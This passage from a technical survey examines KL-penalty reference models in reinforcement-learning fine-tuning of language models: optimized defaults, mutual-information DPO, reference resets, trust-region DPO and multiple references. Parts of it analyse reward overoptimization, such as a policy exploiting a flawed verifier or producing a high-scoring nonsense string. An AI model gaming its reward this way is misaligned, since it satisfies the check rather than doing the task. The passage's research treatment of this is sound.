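In one run with a four-legged body, the divergence from the default was low while the body walked between targets and rose sharply near each target, where it had to stop and turn. The theory predicts this pattern because the default can supply walking, which is much the same whatever the goal, and the agent is penalized only where the goal matters. A default with restricted information also worked better than an older copy of the policy.

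Even a default that was the same in every state helped in a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, where the agent had 648 possible actions. The default learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, and agents trained with it did better than agents with a uniform default. The advantage disappeared when the researchers went back to a smaller, hand-selected set of actions, apparently because that selection already reflected some of what the default had learned.

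*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement. A "teacher" receives hints taken from a stronger model's successful attempts at a task, and a "student" is the same network without the hints. The teacher's objective is its reward minus β KL(teacher || student), so the student serves as a learned default. On a travel-planning benchmark, the best version with Qwen3-8B succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 28% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of that gain may come from the hints, but the penalty seems to matter too, since β was important for the best performance in 17 of the 21 configurations across this method and a related one.

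The arrangement can also fail. In some runs that trained only the teacher's objective, with hints that merely named the tools to use, teacher and student became almost identical. The teacher learned to ignore the hints and did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. This happened even at β = 0, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation, and the shared parameters are a likely cause. When Penaloza and colleagues measured the divergence from the original base model instead, the results got worse.

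The mutual information also limits how closely a student can match its teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) studies a student that is given only a mathematics problem and trained to imitate a teacher that is also given a worked solution. By the decomposition, the best student matches the teacher's average over the solutions compatible with what the student has. The remaining loss is the conditional mutual information, which further training cannot remove.

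The teacher's advantage was measured by cutting off Qwen3-1.7B's attempts partway and letting the teacher and student versions each finish them. On attempts that had failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. A student trained only on successful attempts improved more than one trained on all attempts, and the difference grew with model size.

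Hossain and colleagues also note that each problem has one worked solution in the dataset, so a sufficiently capable student could in principle infer the solution from the problem. The solution would then add no information in the strict sense, and the mutual information would be zero. Information theory describes only the limit set by what the input contains, but a default is also limited by what its network can work out from that input.

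It also matters whose responses the average is taken over. In an example from *PAST* (2026), a response is a string of bits, and a checker accepts it only if all the bits are the same. The student writes random bits. The teacher is given the last bit of the student's attempt and would write that bit at every position, so on its own it always succeeds. Given the student's earlier bits, the last bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the student already matches the average teacher. The mutual information is log 2 at every position, but the mismatch is zero and training changes nothing. With ten bits, the student still succeeds only once in 512 attempts on average.

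Suppose we average over the teacher's own responses instead. Half are all zeros and half are all ones. Their marginal policy picks the first bit at random and then repeats it, which succeeds every time. The information penalty is log 2 for the whole response, since the first bit determines the rest.

### Mutual-information DPO

Tutunov and colleagues tried to bring the optimized default into preference training. They start with a default ζ(y) that doesn't depend on the prompt, and show that optimizing it turns the KL penalty into the mutual information between prompts and responses. They then follow the derivation of DPO and arrive at its loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, with ζ in place of the reference model:

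−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / ζ(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / ζ(y_l)] ).

By choosing different defaults, they recover DPO and seven of its variants.

Setting ζ equal to π_ref(y|x), which depends on the prompt, recovers DPO itself. The algebra still works because the tilted policy solves the problem separately for each prompt, but the argument from mutual information no longer holds. Once the default may vary with the prompt, the best default is the policy itself, and the penalty is zero. For SimPO, a variant without a reference model, the required ζ depends on the policy in training and on which response the rater preferred. An agent couldn't start from such a default, because it would need to know the rater's preference before choosing a response. The unification shows that these losses have a common form, but not that they all limit information.

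Tutunov and colleagues also suggest minimizing the loss over π and ζ together. They prove that the minimum loss is then no higher than with any fixed ζ, and they present this as an advantage. But minimizing over any extra variable in the loss would give the same inequality, and a lower loss need not mean a better policy.

Suppose a rater prefers A to B in a single comparison, β = 1, and the policy gives each response probability 0.5. If ζ also gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.693. Changing ζ to 0.01 for A and 0.99 for B lowers the loss to 0.010 without changing the policy. The loss can fall even if the policy gets worse. If the policy gives A probability 0.1 and ζ gives A 0.001, the loss is 0.009, although the policy now produces the rejected response nine times out of ten.

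For any policy that gives every response some probability, setting ζ(y) proportional to π(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/β) fits the preferences for that prompt as well as the true reward would. The data then don't determine which policy is best. A default that ignores the prompt must be the same for every prompt, which helps if the same responses recur. But long responses rarely recur, so ζ could adjust to each one separately. Tutunov and colleagues restrict the range of allowed defaults, which would limit this problem but not prevent it.

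This preference loss moves the default, ζ, in the wrong direction. The information cost is lowest when ζ matches the policy's average behaviour, so ζ should give more probability to responses that the policy learns to prefer, but the preference loss falls when ζ gives them less. A sounder method would compute ζ from the policy's own responses and use the preference loss only to train the policy. Tutunov and colleagues report no experiments, so the practical effect is unknown.

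### Whether a pretrained model is already an average policy

A well-trained base model resembles the optimized default in one sense, because it approximates a marginal policy. Many different people could have written the next words of a given text, and the model's input doesn't fully identify the writer. If each writer is a context, the prediction with the lowest average divergence is the marginal over all the writers who could have produced the text so far.

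The reference model is an average of what people wrote. The optimized default is an average of the policies that would best earn the reward at a given β. The two would coincide if people wrote as those policies do and if each kind of writer were as common in the training data as the corresponding kind of user. Neither condition is likely to hold. A web page that opens with a question may continue with five more questions instead of an answer, and an opinion that fills forums may be rare among the model's users. Instruction tuning brings the reference model closer to useful answers, but the model still averages over the people who wrote the demonstrations.

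Developers could estimate the mismatch by fine-tuning a separate copy of the reference model for each of several groups of users, then sampling responses from randomly chosen copies. The estimate is the mean log-ratio of each response's average probability across the copies to its probability under the reference model. If training reached the tilted policies, a reference model that can produce every response is the optimized default exactly when the mismatch is zero. The two-user example shows, though, that a small nonzero mismatch proves little.

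### What a fixed reference model supplies

The mutual information depends on how responses vary with the context, not on what the responses are. If an agent consistently replaced one response with a different string that earned the same reward, the mutual information would stay the same. Galashov and colleagues make a similar point about their learned default, which favours no particular behaviour in advance. That is acceptable for a walking body, because the reward and the laws of physics determine which movements work. But the main reason to give a language model a reference model is that the reward leaves out most of what makes text good, and a default that favours nothing in advance can't make up for that.

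Suppose the reward model gives a nonsense string a high score on every prompt, and the reference model gives that string a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy that always produces the string then has a divergence of 100 nats from the fixed reference, which is a penalty of 10 units of reward at β = 0.1. With an optimized default the penalty is zero, because the policy does the same thing in every context and the default can match it exactly. The protection a KL penalty can offer against a wrong reward therefore depends on the default not adapting to the policy.

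An optimized default can discard good responses too. In another simulation by Genewein and Braun, actions are patterns on a three-by-three grid of black and white cells. One task rewards black cells but requires an entirely white row and column, so the best patterns are the 9 with four black cells in a two-by-two arrangement. A second task gives the same reward to all 126 patterns with exactly four black cells. With β = 0.1, the agent used the 9 shared patterns for both tasks and gave the other 117 a probability of zero, although they were just as good in the second task. Using them would have revealed which task the agent was doing and increased the mutual information.

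With a fixed reference model, the policy for the second task would keep all 126 patterns in their original proportions. An optimized default reduces variety whenever a narrower set of responses works equally well in several contexts. A language model trained with an optimized default might answer requests for a poem, a toast and a birthday card with the same verse, if the reward model scored that verse as highly as any other response.

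## Reference models that change during training

A reference model protects against a wrong reward only while it stays fixed. Some methods copy the current policy into the reference many times in one run, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves between copies but not how far it ends up from the original model.

### What repeated rounds add up to

Suppose a developer trains to the exact optimum at β, makes the result the new reference model, and trains again on the same reward. If π_k is the policy after round k, then

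π_k(y) ∝ π_{k−1}(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where the sign ∝ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Applying the formula again to π_{k−1}, and so on back to the original model, gives

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β).

Ackermann and colleagues derive in an appendix that n exact rounds at β produce the same tilted policy as one round at β/n against the original reference. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 produce the β = 0.25 policy.

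| round | β of an equivalent single run | A | B | C | mean reward | KL from previous round (nats) | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.350 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.385 | 0.280 | 1.106 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.779 | 1.752 | 0.161 | 2.002 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.908 | 0.066 | 2.535 |

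The divergences of the four steps add up to 0.759 nats, although the final policy is 2.535 nats from the original. Smaller steps reduce the sum further. Forty rounds at β = 10 reach the same policy, and their divergences total about 0.08 nats. A developer who monitors only the KL from a recently refreshed reference therefore can't tell how far the model has moved from the original.

In Bayesian terms, using each posterior as the next prior is valid when each round brings new evidence. Here the same reward serves as the evidence in every round, so n rounds count it n times.

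The guarantee against a wrong reward changes too. With the round-three policy as the reference and β = 1, the final policy's objective is 1.842. This is its worst-case average reward if the errors fit the adversary's budget. With the original model as the reference, it is 1.908 − 2.535 = −0.627. The higher figure holds only if the reward model doesn't overrate the round-three policy's responses on average, and that policy already answers C 78% of the time.

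*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with imperfect automatic checks, points out that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty keeps exploits rare only if they are rare under the reference model, and resets can make them common there. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a thousand under the original model and receives a reward of 1, while everything else receives 0. At β = 1, each round multiplies the exploit's odds by about 2.718, so after seven rounds the model uses it more than half the time.

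The original model still influences the result after any number of exact rounds. Responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, and responses that the original model could not produce remain impossible.

### Ortega's unfinished algorithm

Ortega's draft *Stochastic Blahut Arimoto for Fine-Tuning LLMs* turns this compounding into a training method. Rejection sampling at a small β takes many draws, so Ortega chooses a much larger step coefficient b, at which the sampler accepts most responses. (The draft uses the reciprocals of both.) The method then repeats three steps:

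1. Sample responses from the current model, accepting or rejecting each by the rule for b, until N have passed.
2. Stop if all N also pass the acceptance test for the target β.
3. Otherwise, fine-tune the model on the N responses and start again.

In the three-response example, with b = 1 and a target of β = 0.25, the four rounds take 4.2, 2.4, 1.5 and 1.2 draws per accepted response. The total is 9.4, compared with 18.2 for sampling from the target directly, though each round also requires a fine-tuning run.

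The stopping rule doesn't reliably stop at the target, because it tests whether the sampled rewards are close to the maximum, and even the exact target policy sometimes gives responses with lower rewards. In the example, a response from the target policy passes the test 91% of the time, so all 100 responses in a batch pass only about once in 8,000 attempts. With exact retraining, the loop would most often stop after six rounds instead of four, at an effective β of 0.17. A larger batch delays stopping further, while a batch of one has a 22% chance of ending the procedure before any training. If b is constant and fine-tuning is accurate, stopping after b/β rounds would be simpler.

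The assumption that fine-tuning is accurate is also a strong one. A response with a probability of 1% is missing from a batch of 100 more than a third of the time, and a model that fits the batch too closely will stop producing it. Ortega leaves the choice of N and the step size to experiment.

He also notes that the procedure becomes biased once users supply prompts, because the prompts don't come from a process that follows the reward. Suppose two questions are equally common, and the starting model answers the easy one correctly 90% of the time and the hard one 10%. If a correct answer earns 1 and the sampler accepts or rejects question and answer together at b = 1, the hard question's share of the accepted samples falls from 50% to 32% after one round and to 11% after four. The odds between answers to a given question are still right in theory, but the network trains less and less on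 the question where it needs the most training. Drawing the questions at their true frequencies and sampling only the answers would remove this bias.

Ortega then turns to "memory-constrained agents" and writes a new objective, E[r] − β I() in this notation. The draft ends there, without specifying the variables of the mutual information I. Those variables would determine what the default may depend on.

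The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm in the draft's title computes each new default by averaging the tilted policies over contexts. With only one context, the new default is just the tilted policy, so each iteration adds more tilt. Without a stopping rule, the policy would converge to the best response.

In the example of the two users who want opposite answers, the default starts with a probability of 0.9 for A, and β = 1. If only the user who wants A takes part, that probability rises to 0.961 after one round and 0.985 after two, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. If both users take part and contribute equal numbers of accepted responses, retraining on the pooled responses averages the policies tuned for each user, and over repeated rounds the probability falls towards the optimized default of 0.5.

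This update requires equal numbers of accepted samples from the two users. If the developer instead gives both users the same number of draws and pools the accepted samples, the default doesn't change. The tilt for the first user multiplies A's weight by e and B's by 1, and the tilt for the second does the reverse. Adding the two multiplies both weights by e + 1, which leaves the odds at 9 to 1. A stochastic Blahut–Arimoto method for language models therefore needs varying contexts, a fixed share of accepted samples from each, and a default that doesn't depend on the context. The method would train only the default, so the agent would still have to tilt it for each user when answering.

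### Periodic resets in practice

By the compounding formula, resets achieve nothing that a smaller β couldn't. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a gold reward model in place of human raters. They compared a run at β = 0.3 that reset the reference every 200 steps with a run at β = 0.06 that never did. After five resets the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. (Five resets make six rounds, so the exact equivalent would be β = 0.05. No fixed β that they tried matched the resets.)

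The gold model compared each trained model's summaries with the dataset's own. With tuned coefficients, resets raised the trained model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion. The win rate did not improve for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/k in round k, which has the same exact optimum in each round as resetting the reference. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. If training had reached the optimum in every round, the schedule and the resets would have given identical results, so the advantage of resets must come from the path that training takes.

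They argue that the gradient jumps after each reset and shrinks once the reward levels off, which brings the model into a flatter region where the proxy is more accurate. The reset then holds the model near that region, which a falling coefficient doesn't do. Consistent with this, longer rounds gave better results. However, resets did not consistently help in later experiments on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers. Their win rate was slightly higher than that of a fixed reference with the smallest of three models (17.4% against 16.9%) and lower with the largest (49.2% against 52.8%).

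NVIDIA's technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes resets in a much longer run of about 16,000 GPU hours. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions, with β = 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy and cleared the optimizer's memory of past gradients. After the first reset, scores that had been falling began to rise again, with no other settings changed. By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

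The stated reason for the resets is that the KL term increasingly dominates the training loss and makes the updates smaller. The compounding formula suggests that the resets affected the course of training rather than the optimal policy. At β = 0.0001, a reward advantage of 0.01 already multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰ at the optimum, so lowering the effective β further would barely change that policy. The resets also cleared the optimizer, and some later ones coincided with new data or changes to the reward, so the run can't isolate the effect of the new reference.

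A moving reference can also slow down a change that the reward would otherwise cause too quickly. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward favours shorter reasoning, and a model that adapts too fast may learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. The method therefore penalizes divergence from a reference that it refreshes at regular intervals. This prevents one large change, but many small changes can still add up to the same loss of ability if the reward keeps favouring them.

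In all these runs, the default is a snapshot of the policy, taken on a schedule or when the developer chooses, and it is not optimized over contexts.

### Trust-region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, added reference model updates to DPO and two related methods. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update sets the reference's parameters at every step to a weighted average of the policy's parameters, with weight α, and the reference's previous parameters, with weight 1 − α. Despite the title, neither update trains the reference model by gradient descent.

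Updating the reference model during training is meant to counter a known problem in which DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, leaving more for responses that nobody has rated. Training may get stuck in this pattern because the loss flattens as the log-ratios between the policy and the reference grow. Moving the reference closer to the policy shrinks the log-ratios and restores the loss's curvature.

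A hard update also removes DPO's natural stopping point. DPO's updates shrink as the policy's margin over the reference grows, but a hard update resets that margin to zero, so the same comparison can move the policy further. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one response, the reference gives both responses equal probability, and β = 1. One round of exact optimization gives the preferred response a probability of 60%, but four rounds on the same comparisons, with a hard update between rounds, give it 84%.

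The soft reference averages one model's parameters over time rather than policies across contexts, so it isn't an optimized default. At α = 0.6, which worked well in several experiments, the parameters in the reference are on average only two-thirds of a step old, so the reference is practically the current policy.

Trust-region DPO beat ordinary DPO in eight of twelve comparisons, which covered two tasks, three sizes of Pythia model and both kinds of update. GPT-4 judged each comparison on 500 test prompts. With a hard update every 512 steps, trust-region DPO won on 49.4% of summarization prompts and lost on 41.0% at 6.9 billion parameters, but won on 42.0% and lost on 45.6% at 12 billion. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, hard updates every 32 steps raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama 3 base model from 18.2% to 27.7%.

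Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied β and compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the original model. Quality was similar at low divergence, but ordinary DPO's quality fell sooner as divergence grew. This supports the view that moving the reference does more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues later found little benefit from trust-region DPO in their summarization task, where its win rates were within two percentage points of ordinary DPO's for all four models. They suggest that DPO gains little from resets because it has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

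### The data-collecting model as reference

Some methods use the copy of the model that generated the training responses as the reference. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for preference training in which the model keeps generating new pairs of responses for comparison. Earlier methods of this kind updated the data but kept the original reference.

Xu and colleagues trained Gemma-2B at β = 0.1 throughout. On Reddit summaries, DPO with fixed data beat the human-written summary 72.0% of the time. Collecting new data at every step raised this to 77.2%, and also updating the reference raised it to 89.5%. Collecting data only twice and updating the reference in between gave 80.2%.

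A better reference model can't explain the gain, because Xu and colleagues got worse results with a fully trained model as a fixed reference than with a moving one. But the same simulated rater both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the experiment couldn't detect overoptimization. Holding β constant also favours the moving reference, because by the compounding formula it permits a much larger total departure, which one would expect to raise the proxy score.

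The moving reference also made training unstable. With a single set of adapter weights, performance soon deteriorated. Using a running average of the policy's parameters as the reference didn't help, but training five sets of adapters and merging them did.

For agents, the case for this kind of reference is more practical. An agent's session can last minutes, so the learner often receives sessions that an older copy of the model generated. Even with identical parameters, the generation software can assign slightly different probabilities from the training software. Zhang's KLPO therefore uses the copy that generated each session as that session's reference, even when the data come from several older copies. It uses the probabilities recorded during generation, so it needs no separate reference model.

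Tilt accumulates more slowly when the reference is an older copy. If each update reached its optimum relative to the policy from k updates earlier, the equivalent 1/β relative to the original model would grow by the 1/β used in training every k updates. Real updates fall well short of that optimum, but the penalty still doesn't measure divergence from the original model.

Lambert describes related methods that exclude a token from an update when the training and generating models assign it probabilities that are too different, rather than applying a penalty. Recipes for GLM and Kimi models include versions of this. In his group's terminal agent, instability increased in sessions with more than ten assistant turns and was absent in sessions with fewer than five.

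In decision-theoretic terms, the default in these methods is the policy the agent followed when it gathered its data. It serves to keep that data useful, not to reduce the information that later decisions need.

### Several reference models at once

A developer can also penalize divergence from several fixed models, with weights w_i that sum to 1. The weighted penalty is

Σ_i w_i KL(π || π_i) = E_π[log π − Σ_i w_i log π_i].

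The last sum is the logarithm of the product of the π_i, each raised to the power w_i. Normalizing this product gives a geometric mixture of the reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum is this mixture multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalized.

When several policies share one default, the optimal default is the arithmetic mixture of those policies. Here, one policy has several defaults, and the policy with the lowest total divergence from them is their geometric mixture.

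Suppose two equally weighted references disagree about A and C but agree on B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| reference 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| arithmetic mixture | 0.455 | 0.090 | 0.455 |
| geometric mixture | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.339 |
| harmonic mixture | 0.153 | 0.695 | 0.153 |

The geometric mixture favours responses that are plausible under both references, so B rises from 0.09 to 0.32. It excludes any response to which either reference gives zero probability, whereas an arithmetic mixture excludes a response only if both do. The last row comes from an earlier approximation to the problem, which favours agreement even more strongly. The 2025 paper replaces that approximation.

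Because the references disagree, no policy can bring this penalty to zero. In the example, it is at least 1.27 nats. The developer chooses the references and their weights, so nothing optimizes the default here either.

The formula offers a way to combine a moving reference with a fixed one. Suppose the penalty gives weight w to the original model and 1 − w to the policy from the previous round. If t_k is the total tilt after k exact rounds, meaning that π_k ∝ π_ref exp(t_k r), then

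t_k = (1 − w) t_{k−1} + 1/β.

This converges to 1/(wβ) instead of growing forever. With β = 1 and w = 0.25, the policy approaches the one that a single run at β = 0.25 would produce, and further rounds don't take it beyond that. The original reference still limits how far the policy can move in total, while the moving reference limits how much it changes in each round.

### Training without a reference model

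Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus amounts to using a uniform default, so only the reward distinguishes sensible text from nonsense.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested such a bonus, scaled by response length, on Reddit summaries. At the learning rate that suits KL-regularized training, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimized the reward with every bonus they tried. At a tenth of that rate, the better runs beat the dataset's summaries 50–55% of the time, up from 30–35% before training. But a run with no bonus reached about 50%, so the bonus contributed little.

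With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, every run without a KL penalty overoptimized, and none beat the starting model, even at a twentieth of the learning rate. Training with a KL penalty still gave strong results at the full learning rate over the same number of steps. The entropy bonus tended to rise in the failing runs, so it was rewarding the drift it was supposed to prevent. Tightening the limit on individual updates from 0.2 to 0.0001 didn't help.

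The KL penalty did not reliably prevent overoptimization either. In the same study, changing only its coefficient turned a good run into an overoptimized one. The KL divergence alone did not predict collapse, since the smaller and larger models ended at almost the same divergence from their starting points, but only the larger one collapsed.

SimPO, a preference-training method with no reference model, works well on fixed data even though Çağatan and Akgün derive its loss from a similar entropy objective. They suggest that the dataset limits which responses the model learns from. SimPO also requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin, which has an effect similar to that of the reference model's log-ratio in DPO. Çağatan and Akgün measured that log-ratio during DPO training and found that its average stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant could roughly replace it.

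The KL penalty is easier to drop when training uses automatically checked answers. If correct answers earn 1 and others 0, the reward is highest when every answer is correct. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that the reference model restricted to its correct answers is therefore optimal without the penalty. For a question that the reference answers correctly 20% of the time, this policy's KL divergence from the reference is only log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. However, any other distribution over correct answers earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't ensure that training finds this one.

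Reinforcement learning may keep a model close to its starting policy even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which Lambert cites, found that training on a model's own samples with reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting policy in KL. The divergence on the new task also predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96.

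*Scaling Up RL* keeps a small KL penalty even when answers are checked. It argues that dropping the penalty suits base models, which have to change a lot to learn to reason, while models that already reason well benefit from the stability it adds.

How much the penalty helps depends on how the answers are graded. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics, using either a fixed rule or a small language model to grade the answers. The runs with a penalty used an untuned β of 0.05. With the rule, a half-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it, while the penalty made almost no difference to a model three times as large. With the language-model grader, the larger model started at 37.5% accuracy and ended at 1.9% without the penalty and 55.5% with it.
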